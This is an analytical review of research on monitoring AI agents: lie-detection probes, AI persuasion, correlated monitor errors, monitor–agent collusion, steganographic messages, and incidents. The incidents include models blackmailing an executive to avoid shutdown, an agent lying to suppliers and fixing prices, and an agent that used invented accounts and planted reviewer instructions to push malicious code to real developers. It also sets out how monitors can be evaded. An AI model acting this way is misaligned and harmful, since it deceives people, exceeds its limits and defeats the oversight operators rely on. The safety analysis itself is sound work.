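| Model acting as the agent | Leading probe, 1% false alarms | Leading probe, 5% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1% | GPT-6.1 Sol, up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 94% | no usable threshold | 77% |
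| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 46% | 79% | no usable threshold | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 89% | 65% | 92% |

The probes' advantage is largest when the operator tolerates few false alarms. On Qwen3.5-397B, at a 1% false alarm rate, the leading probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the violating steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3. Their AUROC scores were much closer, at 98.7% for the best probe in SHADE-Arena and 97.7% for the best text monitor. AUROC covers every threshold, including those with too many false alarms to be useful, so monitors with similar scores can still differ greatly when few false alarms are allowed.

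At 5%, GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the leading probe on two of the three agents. It did poorly at 1% because it gave too many innocent steps its maximum score. The researchers counted any request that the monitor refused or the provider blocked as a maximum score, which also affected two Claude models. For Claude Opus 5.5, refusals and blocks covered about 5% of innocent steps. A company that rents its monitor may face the same problem, since the most suspicious traffic is the most likely to trigger the provider's filters.

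These rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set each threshold on the same innocent steps they used to measure false alarms. The agents also had explicit instructions to pursue the side task, and a model that had developed its own aim might represent it differently. Model size also matters, since the best probe on the smallest Qwen model flagged only 14% of violating steps at a 1% false-alarm rate.

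Another of their tests suggests that operators should ask the question promptly. The researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest the model may not have believed it had the goal when dealing with free users. If an agent makes offers only in certain situations, questioning it later in a different one might reveal nothing.

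### What makes an AI's arguments persuasive

A recruiter does not have to lie. The best evidence suggests that AI models persuade people mainly by giving them good-looking information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had.

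To help the human side, the researchers let the debaters choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For comparison, another group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
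| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, the AI models also persuaded participants to donate more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Participants could give any part of the bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

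To find out why, the researchers restricted some AI models to messages of human length at human speed. Unrestricted models wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under the restriction, the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the human and AI groups.

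The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. The link between factual claims and persuasion is a correlation, although claims predicted persuasion better than word count did. The researchers had told the AI models to persuade by providing information, so other strategies might work differently. Emotional language does not seem to explain the result, since the models used fewer emphatic words than the humans did. A monitor looking for hype or pressure might well have rated the models as more restrained than the humans.

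How far this applies to recruitment is uncertain. The participants were paid volunteers who discussed public policy or gave away small sums, whereas a contractor who ignores a client's instruction risks losing work. He might also read one email rather than engage in a long chat. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That fading does little to protect operators, because an agent trying to keep a server on until Monday needs the contractor to stay convinced for only a few days.

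Operators could cap the length and speed of an agent's messages as a safeguard, without having to judge their content. In the experiment, this restriction removed the AI's advantage over skilled humans. But the restricted models were still about as persuasive as coached debaters, and the cap would also slow down honest work.

### Separating manipulation from a good argument

Because manipulation often involves deceit, a monitor could look for false claims. It might use a fact-checking system like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used to analyse the conversations in their study, which extracts each factual claim and checks it by searching the web. But an AI can make false claims by mistake, and the models in the study varied widely in accuracy. A false claim is therefore weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

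Checking more claims also produces more false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, and these errors are independent, an entirely accurate conversation with 37 claims has about a 31% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The operator could flag a conversation only after several claims are rejected, but then a single decisive lie would get through. The checker also cannot use public sources to verify many of the claims that matter at work, such as whether the customer orders on a server have a backup.

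Recipients are unlikely to fill these gaps. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. People who do not notice they have been misled have less reason to report the AI.

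True and relevant arguments are even harder to flag. Suppose the purchasing agent's warning is true, and switching off the server would wipe customer orders. The message then contains no lie or threat, and an honest employee might write the same words. The message is a problem because the agent is using it to get around an instruction, but the wording doesn't show that. A monitor that flagged every accurate, persuasive message would flag much of the agent's legitimate work.

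An operator can do better by asking what the recipient would do if the argument succeeded. In the server example, the contractor would leave the machine on despite the instruction to switch it off. A monitor given that instruction could flag the message without deciding whether it was manipulative. This works less well when no instruction covers the subject. An agent might spend months giving a manager accurate but one-sided reports about a project's value, and each could be consistent with everything the operators had asked for.

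Lie detection has a similar gap, because Hollinsworth and colleagues built their probes to recognise statements that a model believes to be false and explicitly excluded statements that are misleading but true. Their follow-up question might close this gap, since an agent that truthfully warned the contractor about the orders would still be lying if it denied doing anything unasked. They report no separate results for true but unauthorised persuasion, so this remains a hypothesis.

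In an experiment reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), researchers measured models' existing views on subjective questions and then had them argue for different positions. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If this also holds for requests to people, a scheming agent that sincerely thinks the server should stay on may be both more convincing and harder for a lie detector to catch.

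### Offers of payment

Raghav's preliminary trials with Qwen3-32B included two conditions that resemble bribery. In one, the peer could propose a trade for the secret. This was one of seven persuasion tactics, which had leak rates from 0% to 50% over four to six episodes each. Plain requests had a leak rate of 43% over 30 episodes. In the other condition, the target stood to gain from sharing the secret and shared it in 7 of 11 episodes, compared with 4 of 9 when it had nothing to gain.

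These samples are much too small to show whether an inducement makes an agent more likely to break a rule. Raghav also ran the trials to choose a design for the main experiment, so the trials measured how often the target leaked, not whether a monitor noticed the offer. The headline rates from Hollinsworth and colleagues cover hidden tasks as a whole, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion of people but had no monitor trying to detect it. None of these experiments therefore gives a detection rate for an AI that secretly offers a person money.

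A direct test would need innocent offers that closely resemble the covert ones. Researchers could have a purchasing agent offer contractors £300 for weekend work, some approved by the company and some contrary to an instruction. They could then count how many offers of each kind a monitor flagged, first when given only the emails and payments, and then when given the instructions as well. The test could also include favours that leave no payment record, such as a promise of future work.

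## Collusion between monitor and monitored model, and hidden messages

Most monitors, like the agents they monitor, are language models. A detection rate measured on planted messages may therefore overstate how well a monitor performs on an agent that resembles it. For example, the purchasing agent might offer the contractor £300 to keep the server running, and its monitor might give the email a low suspicion score even though it has the shutdown instruction.

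The two models may share a blind spot, in which case both mistook the payment for a reasonable expense. The monitor may instead be lenient, excusing a model like itself for something it would flag in anyone else's email. Or it may be colluding deliberately, so that it recognises the offer but does not flag it, in order to help the agent. The operators get the same low score in all three cases, but each failure needs a different remedy.

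### Shared blind spots

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

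Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A company that buys its monitor from a different supplier may therefore get less independence than it expects.

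Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, marking other models' answers against their own. Each judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted any wrong answer it had also given. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers it had missed. A trusted monitor is often weaker than the agent it monitors, so it might also flag good work it doesn't understand.

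Models also make correlated errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors reduces the variance of the error by only about 15% if the errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% if the correlation is 0.2.

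Some pairs of models make the same mistakes much less often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives four example pairs from a test of difficult science questions. Depending on the pair, both models gave the same wrong answer in 2% to 47% of the cases where at least one was wrong. Operators could measure this overlap before choosing a second monitor, but they would need to use suspicious messages, because models that fail the same science questions do not necessarily miss the same covert offers.

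### How correlated misses change the odds

Two monitors that each miss 20% of covert approaches will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent. If their blind spots coincide, they will both miss 20%, and the second monitor adds nothing. In general, if each monitor misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 20% and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 12%.

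Correlation also matters when a single monitor reads several messages from one agent. The earlier calculation, which gave an agent about a 1% chance of making five approaches unnoticed, assumed that the monitor's errors on each message were independent. But the monitor may miss every message for the same reason.

The table compares that calculation with an extreme case, in which the monitor is equally likely to miss every approach or none. Recipients still report one approach in five, independently of the monitor.

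| Approaches | All go unnoticed, independent misses | All go unnoticed, monitor misses all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 32% |
| 5 | 1% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 5% |

The monitor catches half of all approaches on average in both columns, so measuring only the average would not distinguish them. In the right-hand column, the chance of catching the agent rises with repeated approaches only because recipients may report it. If no recipient did, the agent would have a 50% chance of going undetected however many approaches it made.

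A real monitor would probably fall somewhere between catching each approach independently and catching either all of an agent's approaches or none. If it were equally likely to catch 90% or 10% of a particular agent's approaches, all five of five approaches would go unnoticed about 30% of the time. Operators can look for this pattern by planting several approaches in the same style and checking whether the monitor tends to catch all of them or none.

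### Giving monitors different evidence

Operators can make monitors more independent by giving them different records to read. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this on invented payments with twelve monitors. Each monitor combined one of four small models with one of three sources of evidence: the invoice email, the company's own record of the vendor, or the vendor's web portal.

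In simulated attacks, false evidence led monitors to approve a fraud only if they read the source containing it. Three approvals based on the same email were therefore little more reliable than one. Zanolini compared rules that counted approvals with one that required approvals based on at least two sources. The two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no safer.

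Zanolini worked alone and used artificial payments, and a worst-case test registered in advance failed. One attack left only monitors from a single source willing to approve correct payments, so no rule could make the twelve monitors both safe and useful against every attack. Adding a simple program that compared each payment with the vendor record solved this problem for the attacks in the study, because persuasion can't change such a program's answer.

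These checks show only whether a payment matches the records, and Zanolini excludes payments that are in order but should never have been made. The £300 for weekend support is one such payment, so adding monitors would not help unless at least one of them had the shutdown instruction.

### Leniency towards similar models

A model can judge an action less accurately when it has just taken that action itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions for risk or correctness. The actions appeared either in a fresh conversation or as the model's own work earlier in the same conversation. In a coding test, ratings in a fresh conversation separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when a model rated its own code in a later turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one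 reply. It stayed at 0.99 when a model rated another model's code in the same formats.

Some individual ratings changed far more than this. In a simulation where a model could forward confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a genuine leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

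Simply telling a model that it had written insecure code barely affected its rating, and giving it more time to reason did not consistently help. Operators can largely avoid the problem by having the monitor read each email in a fresh conversation. They should not rely on the purchasing agent's own answer about whether its email was risky. They also need to test each monitor on actions the same model has just taken, because the bias often disappears with ready-made examples.

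A separate monitor built on the same model as the agent might still favour the agent's work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Each ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Even models with some of the weakest answers did this, so answer quality does not explain it.

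This preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that judge both text and images. When models based on Alibaba's Qwen judged other Qwen-based models, they showed a preference for the model being judged in nine of the twelve possible pairings.

*UDA* (2025) found that models' bias towards their own answers ranged from −38% to +90% on one test, so some models underrated their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a judge may also score its own answers higher because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures the bias against reference judgments of each answer's quality.

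Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list. The judges no longer favoured their own selections when these were unlabelled. Once the researchers added labels, the judges raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered the scores of the others, whether or not the labels were true.

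Familiar style and labels may therefore explain much of what looks like loyalty. Operators can easily leave the agent's name and model out of the text the monitor reads, although Khullar and colleagues' results suggest this will not always make much difference. Familiar style is harder to remove, which is a reason to choose a monitor from another model family. However, the judging studies measured which answers models prefer, and a model that prefers its own writing might still flag a covert offer written in the same style.

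### Deliberate collusion

Khullar and colleagues note that failures resembling collusion can occur in models with no hidden plan, so a monitor's failure to flag an email is weak evidence of collusion. There is some evidence, though, that models will protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model it tested did this, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, although nobody had given them that goal. Their methods included deliberately making errors and pretending to be aligned. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting that the cause could be a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity among AIs.

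For the same reason, a monitor might be less likely to flag an agent if it were told that a flag would lead to the agent's shutdown. Operators could leave this out of the monitor's instructions, but a capable model might infer it.

Warning agents about monitoring seems to be a weak deterrent to collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers told agents that their behaviour, reasoning or both would be monitored. The warnings generally reduced collusion only marginally, and in one case an agent colluded significantly more after learning that its reasoning would be monitored.

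Retraining looks more promising. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) reports that training on 300 honest reviews of one kind of misbehaviour reduced deliberately trained collusion on four other kinds from 91% to 16–18%. However, operators can use this remedy only after catching the monitor colluding at least once.

Activation probes might detect collusion that leaves no trace in the text, but they are difficult to test fairly. If researchers tell some agents to collude, a probe can score well just by recognising the instruction, as *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out. The paper therefore adds agents that receive the same instruction and refuse it. A probe that only recognises the instruction would miss a monitor that had come to collude without one.

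Operators can use planted messages to narrow down why a monitor missed something. In the server example, they could show the monitor the same email in a fresh conversation and say a human employee wrote it. A monitor with a blind spot will probably miss the offer again, but a lenient or colluding monitor may flag it.

Distinguishing leniency from collusion is harder, because a colluding monitor that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. It would be more suspicious if the monitor accurately described the offer when asked what the email said, but scored the email as harmless whenever a flag would have consequences for the agent.

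### Investigators who relied on AI analysts

These problems affect people who use AI to investigate other AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

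The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and tens of thousands of messages between agents. They used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse this material and find passages to read. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check.

GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. The investigators worried that its summaries might be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, or might exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents had been. They noticed no specific lies but were not confident that they would have detected deception. They also thought that reading about agents colluding might make the AI analysts more inclined to collude.

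About 5% of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the analysts were reviewing copies of their own model. Nearly all the rest were running a different internal model, so favouritism towards copies probably doesn't explain most of the problem. The transcripts may also have influenced the analysts, because they included the agents' reasons for their actions. Anthropic's coding check leaves those reasons out.

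Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by changing the analysts' instructions, and they could not have covered so much material in the time without AI. A company that uses a model to review months of its agents' email would depend on it in much the same way. If people read only the messages the model selects, they will not find out what it left out, so they should also read a random sample of the rest.

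### Remedies from human anti-collusion practice

Human organisations have long dealt with inspectors who side with the people they inspect. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, review remedies for this problem and suggest AI versions of them. Their work is mainly conceptual, and they did not test all the proposals.

As one remedy, Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team tuning an agent for performance not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. In the running example, false alarms would delay the purchasing department's orders, so the department would have a reason to make the monitor less sensitive. Giving someone else control of the threshold removes that temptation, but it doesn't help if the monitor and the agent share a blind spot. If the overseers are also AI systems, they might collude too, so someone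 would have to oversee them.

Regulators also rotate their staff so that nobody becomes too close to an industry. Idowu and colleagues suggest likewise rotating the versions of agents and monitors, which could help with correlated misses. Suppose one of two monitors catches every approach by a particular agent and the other catches none, but the operators don't know which is which. If they pick one at random and keep it, they have a 50% chance of missing all five of the agent's approaches. If they instead pick at random for each message, with equal odds, the chance falls to about 3%. Running both monitors on every message would catch every approach, at twice the cost. None of this helps if both monitors miss the same approaches.

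Random audits are particularly useful against collusion because, unlike audits that follow a flag, they do not depend on the monitor's judgement, and an agent cannot predict them. If people read a random 5% of all messages and recognised every offer they saw, they would find at least one of five approaches 23% of the time. With the monitor that misses all or none, the chance that all five go unnoticed would fall only modestly, from 16% to 13%, and the volume of messages limits how many of them people can read. Idowu and colleagues also warn that shared training data can make independent agents appear to coordinate, so auditors may mistake similarity for collusion.

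Antitrust authorities reward cartel members for reporting the cartel. In a European case about truck prices, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving immunity to the first AI agent that reports collusion, or rewarding separate agents for exposing it. But agents might make false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. The threat of punishment also does little to deter an agent if a developer can reset or copy it and erase its record. Some agents may collude without representing their behavior as collusion, in which case they could not report it.

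These remedies can also interfere with one another. Agents that communicate only through fixed forms have fewer ways to conspire, but they may be unable to report a conspiracy. A company that restricts its agents' messages would therefore need to give them a separate way to contact the operators.

### Hidden messages and who can read them

Research has found that language-model agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography. According to *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, steganography can in principle always fool a monitor that reads only the conversation.

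However, a hidden offer is useful only if the recipient can find it. The contractor doesn't know how to look for one, so if the agent hides the £300 offer in a routine email, he will miss it. The agent could send him instructions first, but they would be strange to send to a supplier, and the monitor would see them too. A first approach to a stranger therefore has to use words the stranger can understand, which the monitor can also read.

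The monitor may still miss the offer, since even a plainly worded one can look like ordinary business. People also understand hints, so a remark that the company looks after flexible contractors could encourage someone who wanted extra money, and the agent could deny that the remark meant anything. The contractor may have information that the monitor lacks, such as what the agent said in an unrecorded phone call.

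The argument is weaker still if the recipient and the agent have agreed on a convention through an unmonitored channel, because their messages can then look innocent to everyone else. An agent that has openly recruited one helper may be able to arrange such a convention, making later messages harder to detect. First contact is therefore the monitor's best opportunity, and operators could review messages to new recipients more strictly. They would still need to check messages to existing suppliers, because an agent may make its first improper request to someone it has dealt with for months.

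Another AI may not need any preparation. Two copies of the same model have had the same training, so they might arrive at the same convention without discussing it. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could sometimes identify unknown accomplices through deniable hints. When the agents had no guidance on signalling, monitors with a 5% false-alarm rate caught only 17–45% of the successful cases. This undermines the assumption that strangers have to be explicit, at least when both are AIs.

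Operators may not know whether a person or an AI will read a message. If the contractor has an AI assistant answering his mail, it might respond to a hint that he would never notice. The monitor is also a potential recipient, because it reads everything the agent sends. If it is a copy of the agent, the agent might be able to signal to it in the email it is checking. A monitor from another model family is probably less likely to share a convention with the agent, but operators can't assume this, because models from different companies overlap.

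Even a perfectly hidden offer has to produce help the agent can use. In the server example, the machine would still be running on Saturday. The company could discover that by comparing the server's status with the shutdown instruction, without reading the email.

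## Approaches to people seen in tests and on the live internet

AI agents have threatened, deceived and pressured people to get things the agents' operators had not allowed. In the early cases, the people were fictional. In July 2026, an agent spent more than a day pressuring real software developers to accept malicious code, and its messages can help judge what a monitor could have caught.

### Threats and promises in simulations

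The best-known simulation, from Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025), gave each of 16 models control of an email account at an invented company. Emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

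The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so an agent doing ordinary work would probably resort to blackmail far less often. A monitor would also have a good chance of catching such an email, because a threat to expose an affair would stand out in routine correspondence.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic later reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. Better training may explain this, but the scenario is now well known, so the models may have recognised it.

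In simulated businesses, agents have approached others in ways that are harder to tell from honest work. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents run businesses, had Claude Opus 4.6 manage a simulated vending machine for a year and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model promised suppliers exclusive business in return for lower prices while buying from their competitors. It also lied to suppliers about the prices others had quoted. In a version with several competing agents, it persuaded the others to fix prices.

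A monitor that read only one of the supplier emails would find what looked like a normal negotiation. It would also need records of orders placed with other suppliers to detect that the promise of exclusivity was false. The price-fixing messages would be easier to flag because they openly proposed something illegal. However, the instruction to do whatever it took encouraged unscrupulous tactics, and the suppliers were simulated too.

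### An agent that pressed a real maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs exercises in which an agent must break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of such an exercise with seven models. Across ten of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the live internet.

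| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that AISI had not established whether it tested the two models under matching conditions. The table therefore does not show that Mythos 5 is several times more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to behave this way.

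That agent first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then found a project on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and wrongly concluded that the simulated network depended on it. Its aim was for the project's maintainer, the volunteer who decides which changes to accept, to approve a change containing malicious code. This was recruitment by deceit, because he would not have understood what he was helping with.

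According to The Hacker News, the agent prepared by researching the maintainer and a second developer, checking that an email address was active, and using the project's history to estimate when its target would be online. It packaged the malicious code with a working fix, so the maintainer had a good reason to accept the change. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the agent signed one message in Danish because a maintainer spoke the language.

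The agent also emailed both developers under invented names and followed the emails with five file transfers, three of which were attempts to persuade someone to approve the code. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and posted from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the endorsement would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for checking the code.

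Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, gave the warning. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* cites a Reuters interview in which he said he had begun to doubt his conclusion after both accounts disagreed with him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed he was right. The maintainer then rejected the change.

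Demir's doubts suggest that false agreement among several invented people can sway even someone who has already found the evidence. The persuasion experiments did not measure this effect because they tested one AI talking to one person.

### Three days without anyone reading the messages

The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the change it had proposed on GitHub. AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

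The response was fast, but it came up to three days after the activity began. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation in real time, and it acknowledges that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The alert also depended on the route the traffic took. If the agent had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection, AISI might not have noticed them that day, or at all.

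Containment may have made little difference to the worst case. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent kept trying until it reached its token limit, a cap on how much text a run can process. By then, its success depended on whether the maintainer believed Demir or the invented users. AISI concludes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

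Demir sent his warning to the project's maintainer rather than the agent's operator because he didn't know that he was dealing with an AI, let alone one run by a British government institute. The exposure argument holds only if a report reaches someone who can stop the agent. That would require agents to identify themselves and their operators, but an agent that invents people has already broken a rule requiring this.

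### What a monitor could have noticed

Some of the agent's messages would have looked harmless on their own. The false endorsement was two short sentences from a user who appeared to have read the code. A monitor that saw only that text would have had to examine the code to discover the endorsement was false. With a record of the whole run, it could have detected that one agent was writing from both accounts and flagged the endorsement without examining the code.

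In this respect, the agent's messages would have been easier to judge than the purchasing agent's email about the server. The company in that example needs to know about the shutdown instruction to see what is wrong with the email, whereas an operator rarely has a good reason to let an agent pose as two people who agree with each other. A simple rule against creating accounts under invented names would have covered much of the campaign, but a monitor would still have needed to read the messages to spot a false claim made from a single, honestly labelled account.

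The agent's private reasoning was more explicit than its messages. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes an apparent refusal by a separate model that was summarising this reasoning. It declined to continue because the text was about deceiving maintainers and security reviewers. An operator could treat such a refusal as an alarm, though in this case the Tor traffic triggered the alert that reached AISI's security team.

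An agent can also target the AI monitors that read its text. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions and found that in five of them the agent expected an AI to review its code and tried to include instructions that would influence the reviewer. A monitor reading the same text might be open to the same influence.

AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during an evaluation, along with tighter limits on internet access. It has not published a detection rate for this monitoring, and a single incident is not enough to estimate one. In this incident, though, a monitor would have had many chances to detect the main attack, which lasted about 34 hours and involved emails, file transfers and public posts to several people.

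### Whether the agent thought the people were real

The conditions of the exercise made this behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Some tasks were misconfigured, so they appeared to the agent impossible to finish within the permitted area. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with such faulty instructions. But AISI found that agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where the instructions were sound.

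AISI could not establish whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real". Yet the agent seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. According to Obsolete, it had earlier ruled out a different method because that method would cause real-world harm.

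Anthropic and AISI each replayed parts of the incident in simulation and published their results on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the run from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

Anthropic then edited the agent's notes to warn it that its actions could harm real people. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning before the attack cut the share of replays in which Mythos 5 began it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the agent stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when given explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic called the effect "momentum", because the agent seemed to conclude from its own progress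 notes that it had already justified the plan.

If this pattern holds elsewhere, a monitor that blocks an agent's first improper message and explains why may change what the agent does next. The same explanation a day later would probably have little effect, and the operators would have to stop the agent. Monitoring after the fact is therefore less effective against long campaigns than it appears, even when no single message does lasting harm.

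AISI had less success with warnings. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited a summary of the agent's work to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but that the attack rate did not fall. The two organisations used different methods, and the timing or wording of the warnings may explain why their results differed. Relying on a warning alone would be unwise.

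*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments in more detail. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

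According to The Indian Express, Mythos 5 gave faulty arguments for treating real targets as simulated, but never for treating simulated targets as real. A model that was merely confused should sometimes err towards caution, so AISI described the behaviour as motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it carry on.

Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might accept its calm explanation of why nobody can get hurt. This is another reason to withhold the agent's explanations from the monitor, as Anthropic does with its coding check. The experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that a direct question, like the one Hollinsworth and colleagues added after each step, can reveal something the agent's working notes omit. Leaving the decision to the agent would not be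 enough, because Mythos 5 often acknowledged the harm and attacked anyway.

### How the companies and outside experts responded

OpenAI said the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for evaluation environments, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In October, Anthropic described the false identities as a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its internal evaluations, according to Infobae. Anthropic concluded that the model had stayed focused on its assigned task and had no goals of its own.

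According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also claimed its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is plausible for such blatant deception, but the company has an interest in saying so, and AISI's exercise did not test those systems.

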